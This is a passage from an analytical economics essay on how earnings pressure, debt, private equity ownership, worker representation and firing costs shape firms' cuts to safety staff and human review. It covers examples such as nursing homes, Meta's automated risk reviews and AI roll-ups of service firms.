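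In the US data, companies with better environmental ratings increased their releases more, perhaps because regulators and the public would forgive them one bad year. Busier factories also pollute more, and although the researchers adjusted for production, they could not see whether anyone had switched off pollution controls. It is also unclear whether shareholders lost anything. If most of the harm fell on people living near the plants, it was an externality, and even long-term shareholders might have approved.

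### When companies are short of money

Debt can reduce workplace safety even when a company has no forecast to meet. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied 2,251 US companies from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt relative to its assets was one standard deviation higher, its workplaces had 5.6 percent more injuries the following year. With an average of about 4.1 injuries per 100 employees, that is roughly one extra injury for every 430 employees. Injuries were linked to earlier debt but not to later debt, so they are unlikely to have caused the borrowing.

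Bad management might still explain why a company has both more debt and more accidents. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004, a tax holiday let US companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. In 2008, some companies had a lot of debt falling due just as banks stopped lending. When oil prices moved, oil companies had more or less money for their other businesses. On average, the three tests imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowers a company's injury rate by about 8 to 12 percent. The oil test covers only 19 exposed companies, and Cohn and Wardlaw say they can't rule out other causes, though a single alternative explanation would have to fit three different events.

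They also found that a company's value was 6.1 percent lower for each additional standard deviation in injuries. If injuries caused even part of this difference, owners lose money from poor safety too. That loss alone doesn't show that the cuts are short-termist, since a company that can't borrow may have to give up spending that would pay off later.

Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* that companies with more debt had more product recalls, and more severe ones. To rule out bad products as the cause of the financial problems, they used two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries. Recalls are an imperfect measure of product failures because they cover only the faults that someone finds. If a company dismissed its quality inspectors, its recalls might fall for a while.

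Lenders can add to the pressure to cut safety. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety*, a 2023 paper, finds that workplace safety gets worse after companies breach their loan terms and creditors push them to cut costs. But debt alone can't explain the decline, because injury rates have improved after private equity buyouts, which usually add debt.

These studies measure harm and don't compare cuts in safety spending with cuts in advertising or research, so they can't show that companies cut safety first. Data on safety budgets would be hard to get because, according to Cohn and Wardlaw, companies generally don't track what they spend on safety.

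### How Meta automated its risk reviews

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has handed AI many of the decisions about whether a new feature is safe to launch. Risk assessors used to approve an update before it reached users. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports that, according to internal documents from the spring of 2025, Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire, usually get an instant decision from an AI system with a list of requirements, and then confirm that it had met them. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk or where the team wanted more advice.

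Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit them. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not judge them mainly on privacy. Allyn and Bond report that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. A team that asks for a human review may delay its launch, while any harm to users comes later. This gives the team a reason to focus on the short term even if Meta's shareholders are patient.

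In October 2025, Meta told staff that it would cut jobs in its risk organisation, more than 100 of them according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for products, wrote in a memo that automated reviews had produced more accurate and reliable results. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* questions whether AI was the cause, since the published parts of the memo mention automation but not AI, and Meta had hired heavily in the early 2020s. The teams affected seem to have been responsible for complying with a 2019 privacy settlement, under which Meta paid 5 billion dollars, the kind of rare loss such teams exist to prevent.

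By March 2026, AI was central to the programme. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, writes that in most cases AI makes a first pass and experts double-check it, which leaves them more time for new and serious risks. Engineers can learn about a problem while they are still writing the code. Protti gives no figures for how often the AI misses a risk or the experts correct it.

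*Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) argues that AI can't do the work of human reviewers, who have to spot new dangers, because it only repeats patterns from past decisions. This is too strong, since in Meta's tests of AI for content enforcement, the systems found scams that no review team had caught. The paper's better argument is that an AI trained on Meta's past approvals would learn Meta's past standards. But it also reports that legal, policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved rules that let chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. Keeping people in charge of approvals would not have been enough, because they had applied a bad standard too.

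### Content moderators at TikTok and Meta

TikTok put more than 400 jobs at risk in its London trust and safety operation in 2025 as it expanded AI moderation. The company told a committee of British MPs that its analysis showed a positive effect on users' safety, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025). The committee replied that TikTok had not shared the data or risk assessment behind this claim. The TUC, the British union federation, called the cuts union-busting in an open letter. In November 2026, Elton reported in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026) that dismissed moderators were fighting back.

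TikTok also said that over 99 percent of the harmful content it removed had come down before anyone reported it. This figure leaves out harmful content that TikTok didn't remove. Suppose users post 1,000 harmful videos. AI removes 600 before anyone reports them, TikTok removes another six after complaints, and it never finds the remaining 394. TikTok could truthfully report a rate of 99 percent despite missing almost two-fifths of the harmful videos.

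Some moderation work has moved to other people rather than to AI. Israel (2026) reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that layoffs in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers while the platforms invested in AI and relocated some of the work. In its letter to MPs, TikTok mentioned third parties and specialist teams as well as AI.

Meta (2026) says that in early tests, its newer AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. The company promised to use the systems only once they consistently did better than its current methods, and to keep people for the most serious decisions, such as reports to the police. By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The News International's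 *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) reports a target of more than 90 percent for some formats by the end of the year. If the test results hold up in daily use, this replacement makes users safer.

### What AI can check that people could not

The best argument for AI in these jobs is that it can check everything. Suppose a company makes 100,000 payments a year, and 100 of them break its rules. Its compliance staff check 5,000 at random and recognise 90 percent of the violations they see, so they find four or five. An AI that checks every payment catches 60 violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the legitimate payments. The staff then review the roughly 1,060 flagged payments and confirm 54 violations. They find more than ten times as many violations while reviewing about a fifth as many payments, even though the AI is worse than a person at judging any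 one payment.

If the AI gets worse, perhaps because fraudsters have changed their methods, the company may not notice. Suppose the AI now catches 20 violations instead of 60, and the staff confirm only 18. The company may conclude that its employees and suppliers have become more honest.

To find out whether more violations are being missed, someone has to check payments that the AI passed. A random sample of 5,000 would contain about two missed violations before the change and about four after it. Even if the rate of missed violations had stayed the same, a sample of that size would contain four or more about one time in seven, so finding four would be weak evidence that the rate had risen.

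A cheaper test is to plant 200 fake violations and count how many the AI catches, which would measure its success rate to within about seven percentage points. But the test covers only the kinds of violation that somebody has thought of, so the company still needs people who know the work well enough to think of new ones.

### Who checks the AI

The job of running these tests is even harder to defend than the old compliance check. Suppose it costs 0.2 million a year and prevents a 1 percent yearly chance that the AI fails unnoticed and the company loses 40 million. The job is worth twice what it costs, but it looks like waste in 99 years out of 100. If better AI brought the chance below 0.5 percent, the company would be right to cut the job. Years without a failure would hardly show that the risk had fallen that far, because ten in a row are about 90 percent likely even at 1 percent.

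Meta's promise to audit automated decisions depends on having staff to do the audits. The company made the promise in May 2025, cut its risk organisation that October and announced in April 2026 that it would lay off 10 percent of its staff, about 8,000 people, according to *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (Ruwitch, 2026). Outsiders can't tell how many auditors are left.

Meta does change course when AI clearly underperforms. It considered cutting some teams by up to 60 percent but cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents fell short, according to Stan (2026), *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*. But a missed privacy risk may go unnoticed for years, while unfinished work shows up quickly. A company can sometimes rehire people once someone notices the faults, as Ford did with some of its quality engineers.

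Outside rules can preserve checks that managers would like to drop. Meta's 2019 settlement requires independent privacy audits every other year until 2039, regardless of the company's profit forecast. Allyn and Bond also found that decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters, so users there might be less affected. EU law requires large platforms to protect users from harmful content. But an audit helps only if it tests for risks the AI misses. An auditor who just confirms that every project has a completed questionnaire would miss the same risks.

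Nobody has measured whether companies under earnings pressure cut human review of AI. The studies of injuries and pollution make such cuts plausible, but running a factory too fast is different from dismissing privacy reviewers. Researchers could extend the vesting-date test to the people who audit AI decisions, using job records to see whether their numbers fall faster than those of other staff. They would also need to know what the AI missed after reviewers were cut.

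## What do private equity buyouts show about aggressive cost-cutting?

Private equity funds have a reputation for cutting costs harder than other owners. If hard cuts usually cause damage that takes years to appear, companies these funds have owned are a good place to look for it. In a buyout, a fund buys a whole company mostly with debt, which the company itself then owes (Equitable Growth, *The role of private equity in the U.S. economy*, 2023). The fund usually plans to sell the company within a few years. Researchers have studied thousands of buyouts, and the results differ greatly between industries.

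### What the next buyer can see

The planned sale can make a fund very short-sighted or quite patient, depending on what the buyer notices. Suppose a fund owns the insurer from the first example, replaces its claims reviewers now and sells the company at the end of year 2. The fund keeps the savings of 10 million a year, and the buyer inherits the losses of 8 million a year in years 3 to 6. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the replacement is worth the following to the fund, in millions:

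| What the buyer believes | Change in the sale price | Value to the fund today |
|---|---|---|
| Losses are coming | −25.4 | −3.6 |
| Nothing has changed | 0 | +17.4 |
| The saving will last, and is worth 8 times its yearly amount | +80.0 | +83.5 |

A fund that sells to a fully informed buyer loses 3.6 million, the same as an owner who never sells. A short holding period alone therefore does not make a fund short-termist. But if the buyer thinks there is even a 5 percent chance that the saving will last, and sets the price accordingly, the fund gains from the replacement.

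In Stein's model, a manager's hurdle rate rises without limit as the share of the holding to be sold approaches 100 percent, and a private equity fund normally sells its whole holding. But someone who buys a whole company can usually spend weeks inspecting its records and questioning its managers, which ordinary shareholders can't do.

### More deaths in nursing homes

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) covers about 12,400 for-profit US nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity funds bought 1,674 of them. The study followed 4.2 million short-stay patients covered by Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. After buyouts, the share of patients who died during their stay or in the next 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points relative to other homes, about 2 percent of the average death rate.

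This simple comparison probably understates the harm, because the homes also began admitting healthier patients. Gupta and colleagues therefore based their estimate on how close patients lived to a fund-owned home. Distance strongly affected whether patients went there, but it was unrelated to how ill they were on the measures in the data. They estimated that going to a fund-owned home raised the risk of death by about 2 percentage points, or 11 percent, which implies about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

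After a buyout, frontline staff, who help patients move and keep them clean, spent about 3 percent less time per patient, while registered nurses, who have more training, spent about 10 percent more. Regulators watch the number of registered nurses closely, and a nursing home needs them to qualify for Medicare payments. Earlier research on frontline staffing implies that the cuts to frontline time would raise the death rate by only about 0.25 percentage points, an eighth of the estimated increase. Either the rest of the increase had other causes, or the estimate is too high.

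The homes' reported profit didn't change, but their interest payments more than tripled and their building rent rose by 77 percent. A fund can sell a home's building, take the cash and leave the home to pay rent.

Several points call for caution about these results. Funds don't choose nursing homes at random, although Gupta and colleagues found no sign that deaths were already rising before the buyouts. Their method measures the effect on patients who go to the nearest home, who may be the most vulnerable. A further calculation gave a similar effect for the average patient, but the patients least inclined to use a fund-owned home did no worse there. They also cite a study of five chains in Ohio that found little decline in quality, though it didn't look at deaths. Other research they cite shows that fund-owned homes did as well as others or better during the Covid-19 pandemic.

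It is also unclear whether short horizons caused the harm. If they did, purchases by older funds should do more harm, because those funds are under more pressure to repay their investors soon. Gupta and colleagues found a difference in that direction, but it was too small to distinguish from zero. They point out that all buyout funds have fairly short horizons, so comparing them with one another may miss the effect. And if patients bear all the harm, an owner with a longer horizon might have made the same cuts.

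### More complications in hospitals

Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023), in *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes*, compared 51 US hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 259 similar hospitals, for up to three years before and after each purchase. Relative to the other hospitals, complications that Medicare patients acquired in hospital rose by 25.4 percent, falls by 27 percent, and bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins) by 38 percent, even though the purchased hospitals placed 16 percent fewer central lines.

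These complications are rare, so the increase comes to about one extra case per 2,200 stays. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, but the difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge. The hospitals had also begun treating slightly younger patients and transferring more of them elsewhere, which may explain why fewer died in hospital.

Kannan and colleagues say their results don't prove causation, since funds may have picked these hospitals for reasons the data don't show. More thorough record-keeping is unlikely to explain the increase, because Medicare reduces payments to hospitals that do badly on these measures. The researchers suspect that it came from staff cuts, which other studies have found after buyouts, but they had no staffing data for these hospitals.

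### Where buyouts did no harm or helped

Health care buyouts are not typical. In *The (Heterogeneous) Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts*, Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025) matched thousands of US buyouts from 1980 onwards with Census records and compared each bought-out company with others of similar size, age and industry. The table shows the differences after two years.

| | Listed before the buyout | Privately owned before the buyout |
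|---|---|---|
| Jobs | −12% | +15% |
| Jobs, leaving out units bought or sold | −11% | +5% |
| Revenue per worker | +28%, but very uncertain | +11% |

Davis and colleagues expected this contrast between buyouts of listed and private companies. They reasoned that managers of listed companies may have let costs grow because no single shareholder watched them closely, while private companies more often lacked money to expand. Across all buyouts, more than 80 percent of the estimated gain in revenue per worker came from faster revenue growth, and the rest from having fewer workers.

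These gains don't rule out a hidden loss of know-how. The insurer's revenue per worker would also rise in the two years after it replaced its reviewers. But the employment results also held over five years, and a company that was losing customers would struggle to keep its revenue growing.

Workplace injuries are a better test, because safety is easy to neglect. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) found that injury rates fell substantially and stayed lower after buyouts of listed companies, and that safety violations fell too. The University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the fall in injury rates at 11 to 15 percent. In a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues found no such fall at companies that were already private. They linked the improvement at listed companies to relief from stock market pressure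 for short-term results. Injury rates are also higher at listed companies that just meet their profit forecasts, which is consistent with that explanation.

Buyouts also add debt, which Cohn and Wardlaw had found to increase injuries, so the relief apparently outweighed the effect of the debt. Companies where injuries fell further were more likely to return to the stock market. Investors may have been willing to pay for safety, or well-run companies may be both safer and easier to sell.

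Neither research team seems to have found what it was hoping to find. Cohn told the trade magazine Buyouts, in *Take-privates may make companies safer*, that his team had expected the opposite result, if anything. Constantine Yannelis, who co-wrote the nursing home study, started out believing that private equity firms are often very good at improving businesses, according to Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*.

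Two older studies also suggest that buyouts do not generally sacrifice quality. Bernstein and Sheen (2016) used health inspections in Florida and found that restaurants became cleaner and safer after a fund bought their chain. Lerner, Sorensen and Strömberg (2011) examined patents at 472 companies and found no sign that buyouts reduced long-term research. Later patents cited the companies' post-buyout patents more often than their pre-buyout ones.

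None of these studies measures what employees know, but research on who loses from a buyout gives a hint. *Buyouts with Payouts* (Isen, Richmond and colleagues, 2025) used US tax records and found at most small effects on the vast majority of employees. Only older workers, higher-paid workers and managers had large and lasting losses. They are the people most likely to have institutional knowledge that a firm can't easily replace. However, much of the loss comes from employees who made very large gains by selling their stakes in the company, and many of them may have chosen to leave.

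*Private Equity and Workers* (2025) examines whether funds profit by breaking unwritten promises to staff, such as higher pay later in return for years of loyalty, or by moving workers to where they are more productive. A critical commentary by the US think tank CEPR reports that the study favours the productivity explanation, but that workers who were let go had more unemployment and lower wages.

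### Who notices and who pays

The harm appears where customers can hardly judge quality and someone else pays most of the bill.

| | Who can judge quality | Who pays | After the buyout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | Patients and families, with difficulty | Mostly the government | More deaths |
| Hospitals | Patients, with difficulty | Medicare, for the patients studied | More complications |
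| Restaurants | Diners and inspectors | Diners | Cleaner restaurants |
| Workplaces of formerly listed firms | Workers and inspectors | Partly the employer | Fewer injuries |

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, especially because both bad results come from health care, which differs from restaurants in many other ways. Comparisons within the nursing home industry are more convincing. Gupta and colleagues found that ratings for care standards fell only at homes that got an above-median share of their revenue from Medicare. The homes cut frontline staff, whom regulators watch less closely, and added registered nurses. Gupta and colleagues also cite research by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, who found that buyouts increased staffing where homes faced strong competition and reduced it where they didn't.

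But publishing information about quality deters harmful cost-cutting only if somebody acts on it and the penalty exceeds what the owner saves. The US government publishes a star rating for every nursing home, yet after buyouts the homes admitted 3.3 percent more patients even though their ratings fell. Medicare was already penalising hospitals for complications when complications rose after buyouts.

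For AI, this suggests looking at each task separately:

| Judgment given to AI | Who notices a mistake | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a customer's question | The customer | Usually at once |
| Rejecting a valid claim | The policyholder, who may not appeal | Weeks or months |
| Paying an inflated claim | Nobody, unless someone checks | Perhaps never |
| Pricing an insurance policy | The insurer, from later claims | Years |
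| Preparing a tax return | The tax authority, if it checks | Years |
| Deciding how much care a patient needs | Family or doctors, with difficulty | Days, or never |

A fund that automates customer service badly will probably lose customers before it can sell the company, much as a restaurant chain would. Automating care decisions is closest to the nursing home case. Automating claim rejections is similar because the people harmed may not know they have been wronged.

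Whether the next buyer notices that a seller overstates its AI's accuracy or has badly priced policies depends on how carefully the buyer looks. For example, a buyer could have outside experts review 200 closed insurance claims. If the seller says the AI gets 5 percent wrong and the true figure is 12 percent, the experts should find about 24 mistakes instead of the expected 10. The buyer would have good reason to offer less. A bad pricing system is harder to detect because most of the insurance claims haven't come in yet.

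### How buyout funds use AI in the companies they own

So far, funds seem to use AI mainly where mistakes show quickly. In L.E.K. Consulting's *PE Pulse 2026* (2026), a survey of 100 US buyout professionals, respondents said the companies they owned used AI most often for customer support and software engineering. Few had introduced it widely. PYMNTS's *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (2026) reports that funds have started sending their own AI specialists into those companies.

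Funds have also gone into business with AI laboratories. In May 2026, Anthropic and three investment firms, including the buyout firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, announced a company that will put Anthropic's AI into businesses. The first customers will include businesses the investors own. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026) puts the company's size at $1.5 billion. OpenAI controls a similar company, which has more than $4 billion from investors, according to *OpenAI launches the OpenAI Deployment Company to help businesses build around intelligence* by Advent, one of the buyout firms involved.

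The campaign group PESP (2026) warns that such deals encourage funds to push tools they have invested in, and could speed up job cuts. The conflict of interest is real but probably small. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture* reports that Blackstone is putting in about $300 million, a fifth of the total. Suppose an investor owns a fifth of the venture and 80 percent of the insurer. If the venture earns $1 million a year from selling the insurer AI, the investor's share of that profit is $200,000. If the AI costs the insurer $1 million a year more than it saves, the investor's share of that loss is $800,000. The stake in the venture would therefore change the investor's decision only if the AI's savings nearly covered its cost.

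The OpenAI investors may have even less reason to push their own companies to buy. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) reports that they are guaranteed a return of 17.5 percent a year for five years, even if those companies buy little. Entrepreneur reports that the Anthropic venture will send engineers to regional hospitals as well as to banks and manufacturers. It would be a more serious concern if the hospitals used AI to decide how many nurses a ward needs, rather than for billing.

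### Buying firms in order to automate them

Some investors now buy service firms to replace much of their work with AI, a strategy called an AI roll-up. According to Fortune (2025), they plan to pay about one year's revenue for a call centre operator or accounting firm with a profit margin of 10 to 15 percent. They then aim to automate its main work, cut staff, raise the margin to 40 percent or more and sell the firm.

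Suppose an investor pays 100 million for a firm that earns 12 million on revenue of 100 million, or about 8.3 times profit. If AI raises profit to 40 million and the next buyer pays the same multiple, the price is 333 million. If half of the improvement disappears after the sale, because clients leave or mistakes come to light, the firm earns 26 million and is worth about 217 million, so the buyer has overpaid by about 117 million. Every million of temporary profit adds more than 8 million to the price, which gives an investor a strong incentive to cut too deeply if buyers can't tell that the profit is temporary.

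The strategy has spread quickly. *The AI services transformation may be harder than VCs think* (Loizos, 2025) reports that the venture capital firm General Catalyst has set aside $1.5 billion for it. *Inside the VC Roll-up Craze That Has Taken Silicon Valley by Storm* (Renbarger, 2025) lists accounting, IT services, insurance and law among the targets. Clients in at least three of these fields often can't judge the work themselves. According to Catenaa, the roll-up company Long Lake agreed in May 2026 to buy the listed travel firm Amex GBT for about $6.3 billion.

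On its website, General Catalyst contrasts its approach with that of traditional acquirers who use financial engineering to chase short-term results. In the podcast *The Revolution in Services* (The Cognitive Revolution, 2025), the firm's managing director Marc Bhargava said that teams shadow workers to find out which tasks AI can do. Shadowing could preserve some tacit knowledge before people leave, but a team that watches for a few weeks will see few of the rare cases that need the most judgment.

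Most of the published numbers are forecasts. capitalandclarity, in *The General Catalyst Behind $1.5 Billion of AI Roll-Ups*, reports that General Catalyst expects AI to handle at least 30 percent of standard workflows at Titan, an IT services company, and possibly triple its net margin. Dwelly, which buys British letting agencies, has reportedly cut the time to resolve problems from 50 days to 20 and doubled margins where its AI is in full use. The faster resolution time is encouraging because tenants would notice slow repairs. But Dwelly's AI also checks prospective tenants, and a landlord may not discover a mistake until the tenant stops paying rent months later.

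Buyout funds' own figures have similar limits. In *AI boosts software productivity by up to 10x* (Didymus, 2026), the fund Astorg says that teams at its software companies are about three times as productive as before. In Grant Thornton's *Private equity insights* (2026), 46 percent of private equity leaders said they were expanding AI across functions, but only 24 percent reported revenue growth from it. Nine percent were very confident of passing an audit of their AI controls within 90 days, compared with 22 percent across industries. Grant Thornton sells advice on such matters, but a fund that can't show an auditor how it controls its AI may have trouble convincing a careful buyer that the savings will last.

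Funds may also have to bear the results of their decisions for longer than they planned. In L.E.K. Consulting's survey, 70 percent of respondents expected to sell less than a fifth of their companies in the next 12 months. If the fund that owns the insurer can't sell until the end of year 4, its gain falls from 17.4 million to 5.9 million, even if the buyer suspects nothing. However, more than half of respondents had considered other ways to get cash out, such as having the company borrow to pay its owners a dividend. A fund that has already taken out most of its money has less to lose when the later costs arrive.

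Nobody has yet measured how replacing human judgment with AI turns out at companies owned by private equity funds. The most useful study would follow these companies for several years after the funds sell them. If the savings from AI disappear soon after the sale more often than at similar companies that weren't sold, funds have probably been selling temporary profit to buyers who couldn't recognise it. Researchers could also check whether this happens more in underwriting than in customer service, as it should if it depends on how easily buyers can see the problem.

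## Do worker voice, job protection and patient owners change the choice?

A buyout fund can sell a company before the harm from its decisions shows. Many owners never plan to sell, and in much of Europe a firm that wants to replace a team has to negotiate with its employees' representatives first. If short horizons lead firms to hand over too much judgment to AI, firms with patient owners or influential employees should decide differently. Hardly anyone has tested this for AI, so most of the evidence comes from earlier decisions about machines, jobs and wages.

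### Employees on the board

Codetermination is employees' legal right to seats on the company board or to a say through a works council. In Germany, the supervisory board appoints the executives and makes major decisions. Employees elect a third of its members at firms with 500 to 2,000 employees. At larger firms they elect half, but shareholders keep the deciding vote.

Employee seats on the board could matter because of what employees know. In Stein's model, managers can sacrifice the firm's future because investors don't see them do it. A board member who has worked in claims would have a good idea whether the reviewers are idle or whether the insurer will need them in three years. But employees also want to keep their jobs, so they may call a team indispensable when it isn't. Some economists had a more serious fear, that employees would use their seats to claim more of the profit and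 owners would stop investing.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) uses a German reform to test the effects of giving employees board seats. Stock corporations founded before 10 August 1994 still had to give employees a third of the seats, while those founded after that date had to do so only if they grew past 500 employees. Companies founded shortly before and shortly after the cutoff should otherwise be much alike. Employee seats had no detectable effect on wages, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than about 4 percent. Investment didn't fall, and companies with employees on the board had 40 to 50 percent more long-term capital.

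In *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026), Jäger and Schoefer describe the capital result more cautiously, as slightly higher capital intensity "if anything", so the 40 to 50 percent is probably best read as evidence that capital did not fall. A 2019 version of the study by Jäger and colleagues also found less outsourcing, which suggests these companies kept more of their know-how in-house.

Finland introduced employee representation in 1991 at firms with at least 150 employees. Jäger and Schoefer report small gains in wages and larger gains in output per worker at these firms. Firms could negotiate the form of representation, which mostly gave employees information rather than power. With Shakked Noy, they reviewed studies from several countries and examined ten major reforms in Europe. They found no significant effect on wages, productivity growth or GDP growth, although the country-level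 estimates are imprecise. They think the effects are small because shareholders can outvote employees, because many European firms consult their staff anyway, and because other labour institutions already deal with many of the same problems.

An insurer's shareholders could therefore approve a replacement even if every employee on the board objected. We can also learn little from the German study about the largest companies, where employees have half the seats. But it is evidence against the idea that employees on boards will block new technology. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) reports similar evidence from a survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces. Those with employee representation were more likely to use robots and data analytics. This is a correlation, and well-run firms may be more likely to have both. The survey also predates generative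 AI, and workplaces can use a technology without replacing people with it.

### What a German works council can stop

Works councils are closer to the decision. Employees can elect one in any German workplace with at least five employees, and about 40 percent of German workers have one. Under the Works Constitution Act, its rights depend on what the employer wants to do:

| What the employer wants to do | What the works council can demand | Can it prevent this? |
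|---|---|---|
| Introduce AI | Early information and consultation, and an outside expert at the employer's expense | No |
| Use software that can monitor staff | Agreement on how it is used | Yes, until they agree or a conciliation board decides |
| Change jobs so that people's skills no longer suffice | A say in retraining | No, but it can insist on training |
| Dismiss a large part of the staff | Negotiations over the plan, and compensation | No, but it can force the employer to pay |

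The right to withhold agreement is the strongest of these, but it concerns surveillance rather than the quality of decisions. In practice, the right covers most AI systems because nearly all software records who did what. GÖRG's *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025) says that such negotiations typically take months and delay new technology, and that the two sides usually argue about data protection. An insurer and its works council could therefore negotiate for half a year over who may read the log files without discussing whether the AI can judge a claim.

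The right also has gaps. Bird & Bird's *First Judgement on the Rights of Works Councils when Employees use AI* describes a case in which an employer let staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. The Hamburg Labour Court found no right to codetermination because use was voluntary and the employer couldn't see the data. Reviewers could similarly lose practice by choosing to ask an AI about every difficult claim, with no formal decision for a works council to discuss.

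When a firm dismisses people, the works council negotiates the terms. Simmons & Simmons' *Co-determination in abeyance* (2026) points out that this gets complicated if employees elect a council only after the employer has decided on the restructuring. A council can typically expect to gain time and better terms, as Allianz Partners' six months of talks before its job cuts show.

Owners can benefit from waiting too, as in the example of the fraud investigators, where it was worth waiting a year to learn whether the AI worked. But if the insurer can't use the system until the works council agrees, the talks delay the trial as well as the dismissals, and a year may pass without anyone learning much. An agreement that allows an early trial and settles the jobs later would avoid this. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of personnel, advises firms in Germany to take two steps that would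 shorten the delay: negotiate one master agreement on AI, with additions for each system, and set up a standing joint committee.

A works council's say in retraining may be its most useful right for preserving human judgment. The law firm Freshfields suggests that talks about AI can also be used to agree on training. Most of that training would presumably be about using AI, but a works council could also ask that reviewers decide some claims without it. Employees have their own reason to want this, because the augmentation trap harms the worker even when the firm gains.

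### How firing costs affect dismissal, hiring and automation

Firing costs include severance pay, notice periods and the risk of a lawsuit. They make a firm slower to dismiss employees and also slower to hire, because it may later have to dismiss anyone it hires.

A rule meant to protect workers can lead a firm to automate the next job instead of hiring for it. For instance, an insurer may expect a junior reviewer to be worth 10,000 more to it than an AI system that does the same work. If the rule makes it cost 30,000 to end the reviewer's job, and there is a 40 percent chance that the insurer will later want to do so, the expected cost is 12,000. This is more than the reviewer's extra value, so the insurer will choose the AI, which it rents by the month and can cancel.

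The best-known test of job protection uses US court rulings. Most US employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, but from the 1970s many state courts began to allow lawsuits over some unjust dismissals. Because they did so in different years, *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (Autor, Kerr and Kugler, 2007) could compare states that had changed their rules with states that hadn't yet. After the change, fewer people moved into and out of jobs, and fewer new firms started. Manufacturing plants used more capital per worker, which is consistent with turning to machines, and produced less from the same labour and capital. But employment grew strongly, which the theory doesn't predict, and the three economists call their findings tentative.

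In *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation*, Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2014) studied the same kind of court decisions and reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that firms produced more patents, and more influential ones, especially where employers had to act in good faith. Acharya and colleagues argue that people put more effort into a risky idea if their employer can't dismiss them once it succeeds. They also found that more new firms started, whereas Autor and colleagues had found fewer. Since two careful studies of the same laws disagree about the direction of this effect, relying heavily on either would be unwise.

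The explanation for the patents applies rather well to AI. An insurer that wants to replace its reviewers needs them to explain why they distrust certain repair estimates, but reviewers who expect to lose their jobs afterwards have good reason to leave things out. A credible promise not to dismiss them could get the insurer a better AI system. The US laws would not provide this promise, because they target bad-faith dismissals and rarely stop an employer from closing a department whose work it has automated. European redundancy rules are stricter, but they mostly make such a closure slower and more expensive.

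Job protection also prevents dismissals without necessarily preserving the team's size or skill. A firm that can't dismiss its reviewers may still let the team shrink by not replacing people who leave. If 10 percent leave each year, 73 of 100 reviewers remain after three years, when the losses in the insurer's case begin, and 53 after six. Going back to human judgment is much easier with 73 reviewers than with none. But if those 73 have spent three years approving whatever the AI suggests, the insurer has kept paying them while they lost much of their skill.

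### A simulated labour market without dismissals

Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated how much of the job loss from AI a ban on dismissals would prevent. The model has 300 people looking for work and 25 firms. AI systems enter as if they were job applicants, at 70 percent of the human wage. They apply to five firms per period, while people find openings slowly. A firm hires the cheapest applicant who is good enough. It dismisses a person in favour of an AI if

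$$12\,(w - c_{AI}) > F$$

where $w$ is the wage, $c_{AI}$ the cost of the AI and $F$ the firing cost. The 12 is the number of periods over which the firm counts the saving.

When firing costs were so high that no firm dismissed anyone, AI still left 5.0 fewer people in work, because firms used it to fill openings that people would have filled. When firing costs were low enough to make dismissals profitable, another 7.2 people were out of work, so the high firing costs prevented about three-fifths of the total loss. Most dismissed workers found another job, but they competed with everyone else for openings.

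In the model, when AI cost as much as a person, firms dismissed nobody, but 27.7 fewer people had jobs. Cheap AI had led firms to expand and hire people as well, whereas expensive AI filled openings without creating many new ones. This result depends on the odd assumption that AI systems keep applying for jobs and firms accept them even when they save no money. The parameters are invented and wages can't adjust, so the figures don't describe a real economy. However, US payroll data also show reduced hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI, and protection against dismissal doesn't help people who were never hired.

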